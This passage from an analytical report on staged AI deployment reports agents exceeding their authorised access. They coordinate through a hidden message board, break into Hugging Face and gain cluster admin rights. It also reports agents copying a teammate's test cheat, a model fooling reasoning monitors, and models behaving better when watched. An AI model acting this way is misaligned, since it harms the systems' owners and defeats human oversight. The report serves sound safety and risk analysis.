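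Vaid's results do not show how often this happens in real use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The effect also did not always appear. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In the smaller experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

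The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that agents can influence each other in this way outside an experiment. OpenAI had meant the agents in its cybersecurity exercise to work separately, but they turned a shared software service into a message board. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

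OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this would be unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes, and the first treated the message as permission. Some agents refused to take part. The exercise had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The company found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. A trial with one agent, or with tasks that the agents could solve, would have left out conditions that seem to have contributed to the attack.

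### Opponents who wait

The formulas for clean records are valid only if the failure rate during the trial continues after it. Attackers can deliberately break this assumption by waiting for the general release, so a trial's record may be clean partly because they waited. A criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards while only 20 companies are using it has little to gain by acting at once, and might alert the developer to the weakness. After a general release, the same method works on a model that millions of people use, and its first use would be harder to notice among all the other activity.

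Attackers who do not wait may still change their methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how malicious use of Claude changed after the company's three previous reports, all from 2025.

A limited trial would also produce a clean record for a system that behaves better when it can tell someone is watching, but that record would not apply when no one is watching.

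### Near misses as early warning

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) describes three ways to deal with faults. Engineers can try to prevent them altogether, catch errors before they cause a failure or, where neither is fully possible, limit the damage, recover and adapt. Bloomfield and Rushby think the last approach, which includes staged fielding, suits new technologies for which some learning by doing is acceptable. It does not directly suit systems that are "too important to fail", such as those with existential or irreversible risks, because engineers would learn from the failure too late.

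Experience can still be useful for such systems. The same methods can detect near misses, giving people time to impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage of development or use.

Counting near misses can make a small trial much more informative. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for each accident, and an accident occurs once in a million sessions. A trial of 10,000 sessions has a 1% chance of an accident but will produce about ten near misses, with a less than one in 20,000 chance of producing none. Estimating the accident rate from that count is harder, because the operator has to know the ratio of near misses to accidents, and whatever stopped the near misses from becoming accidents has to remain in place after release. If an alert human supervisor stopped them and the next stage removes that supervisor, the ratio no longer applies.

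OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face attack. In late May, more than six weeks earlier, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out the shared service they were using. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the message board. The leaders handling this incident did not know what the other team had seen in May, so they resumed the cybersecurity tests without understanding the wider problem. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board.

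OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs, which Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Patriot's faulty identification system and the fire engines blocked by Cruise cars had also produced warnings, but these either did not reach the people who could have acted or did not move them to act. Detecting a near miss in a limited trial has little value unless it can stop the next stage of deployment.

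Automatic monitoring can shorten the delay. OpenAI calculated that its current system, which reads the reasoning models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company already had such monitors but had not run them on these tests. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

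However, a monitor can share the mistakes of the model it watches. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its incidents, the ones that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. A simple alarm triggered by any connection outside the test environment would go off regardless of the model's reasoning. This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's broader recommendation to surround AI with simpler systems that engineers can check more thoroughly, although they recognise that many guards, such as those on a self-driving car, need AI to perceive their surroundings.

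Companies can also learn from each other's near misses. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. METR wants AI companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious, according to The Decoder. The Australian review recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Developers can turn failures into tests, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI has built new evaluations from incidents it saw in deployment.

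### Doubt about the claim that comes first

Where a trial cannot safely find the worst failures, more depends on the argument that justified starting it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, a short paper from 2024, give a general formula for the risk that remains when that argument might be wrong, as in Strigini's example of the newly certified airliner. Let qL be the accident probability that a developer claims for each use, and pL the probability that the claim is right. If it is wrong, the accident probability could be as high as qH. The risk on the next use is then at most

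pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH

If a developer claims with 99% confidence that a system causes no more than one accident in a billion uses, but the rate could be as high as one in a thousand if that claim is wrong, the upper bound on the expected accident rate is about one in 100,000. Almost all of that comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so tightening the claim to one in a trillion at the same confidence would make no practical difference.

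The same reasoning applies to a test environment. Suppose a developer is 99% sure its environment is sealed, and that in an unsealed one a model would break into an outside system once in 25,000 runs, roughly the rate in Anthropic's first review. Over 140,000 runs, an unsealed environment would almost certainly lead to an intrusion, so the overall risk is about 1%. Using a model a tenth as likely to break out on each run would reduce this to about 0.4%, while checking the seal until the developer was 99.9% sure of it would reduce it to 0.1%. The developer needs to work on both, but in this example a thorough check of the network connection reduces the risk more.

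Accident-free operation also lowers the upper bound that an assessor can justify for the accident rate. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor with 80% confidence in a claimed rate of one in 100,000 would need 1,000 accident-free uses to justify a bound of one in 10,000. Cautious early use can provide this evidence for an ordinary product. If a single accident would be catastrophic, however, gathering the evidence this way is itself dangerous, and the confidence has to come from another source.

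Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly, and so overlook failures that arise from its surroundings. Anthropic's exercises fit this description, because the design included the model, the fictional company and the hidden text, but not the network connection or the real company with the same name.

### Internal use is also a stage

A developer that cannot contain the harm from a limited release might keep its strongest models for its own staff. Axios reported in November 2026 that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this option. Many no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not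 make it safe.

Anthropic's reply is hard to dispute after the events of the summer. OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and an internal agent entered the Medicare portal. Internal use is a stage like any other because it limits who may give a model instructions, but it doesn't necessarily limit exposure. OpenAI's later review covered billions of agent runs, while the GPT-5.6 preview in June had about 20 customers.

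Internal models may also have weaker safeguards. OpenAI repeated its cybersecurity exercise with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, and found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If that ratio held elsewhere, a million internal runs would carry as much of this risk as 100 million public ones. Internal agents are closer to the developer's most sensitive systems. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, where an intruder might do more lasting damage than in a customer's account.

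Internal use therefore needs its own limits, monitoring and gates. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system that reviewed the sessions of OpenAI's coding agents after they ended. Such review is adequate for learning from small mistakes but comes too late to stop an irreversible one. OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing, and whenever its stronger Astra models use tools for any purpose. It is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

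In September, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* in Hürriyet Daily News. OpenAI also promised to disclose incidents more systematically, including those during development. Outsiders need this information most when a model stays internal, because they have no other way to learn about a deployment stage that may already have reached their computers.
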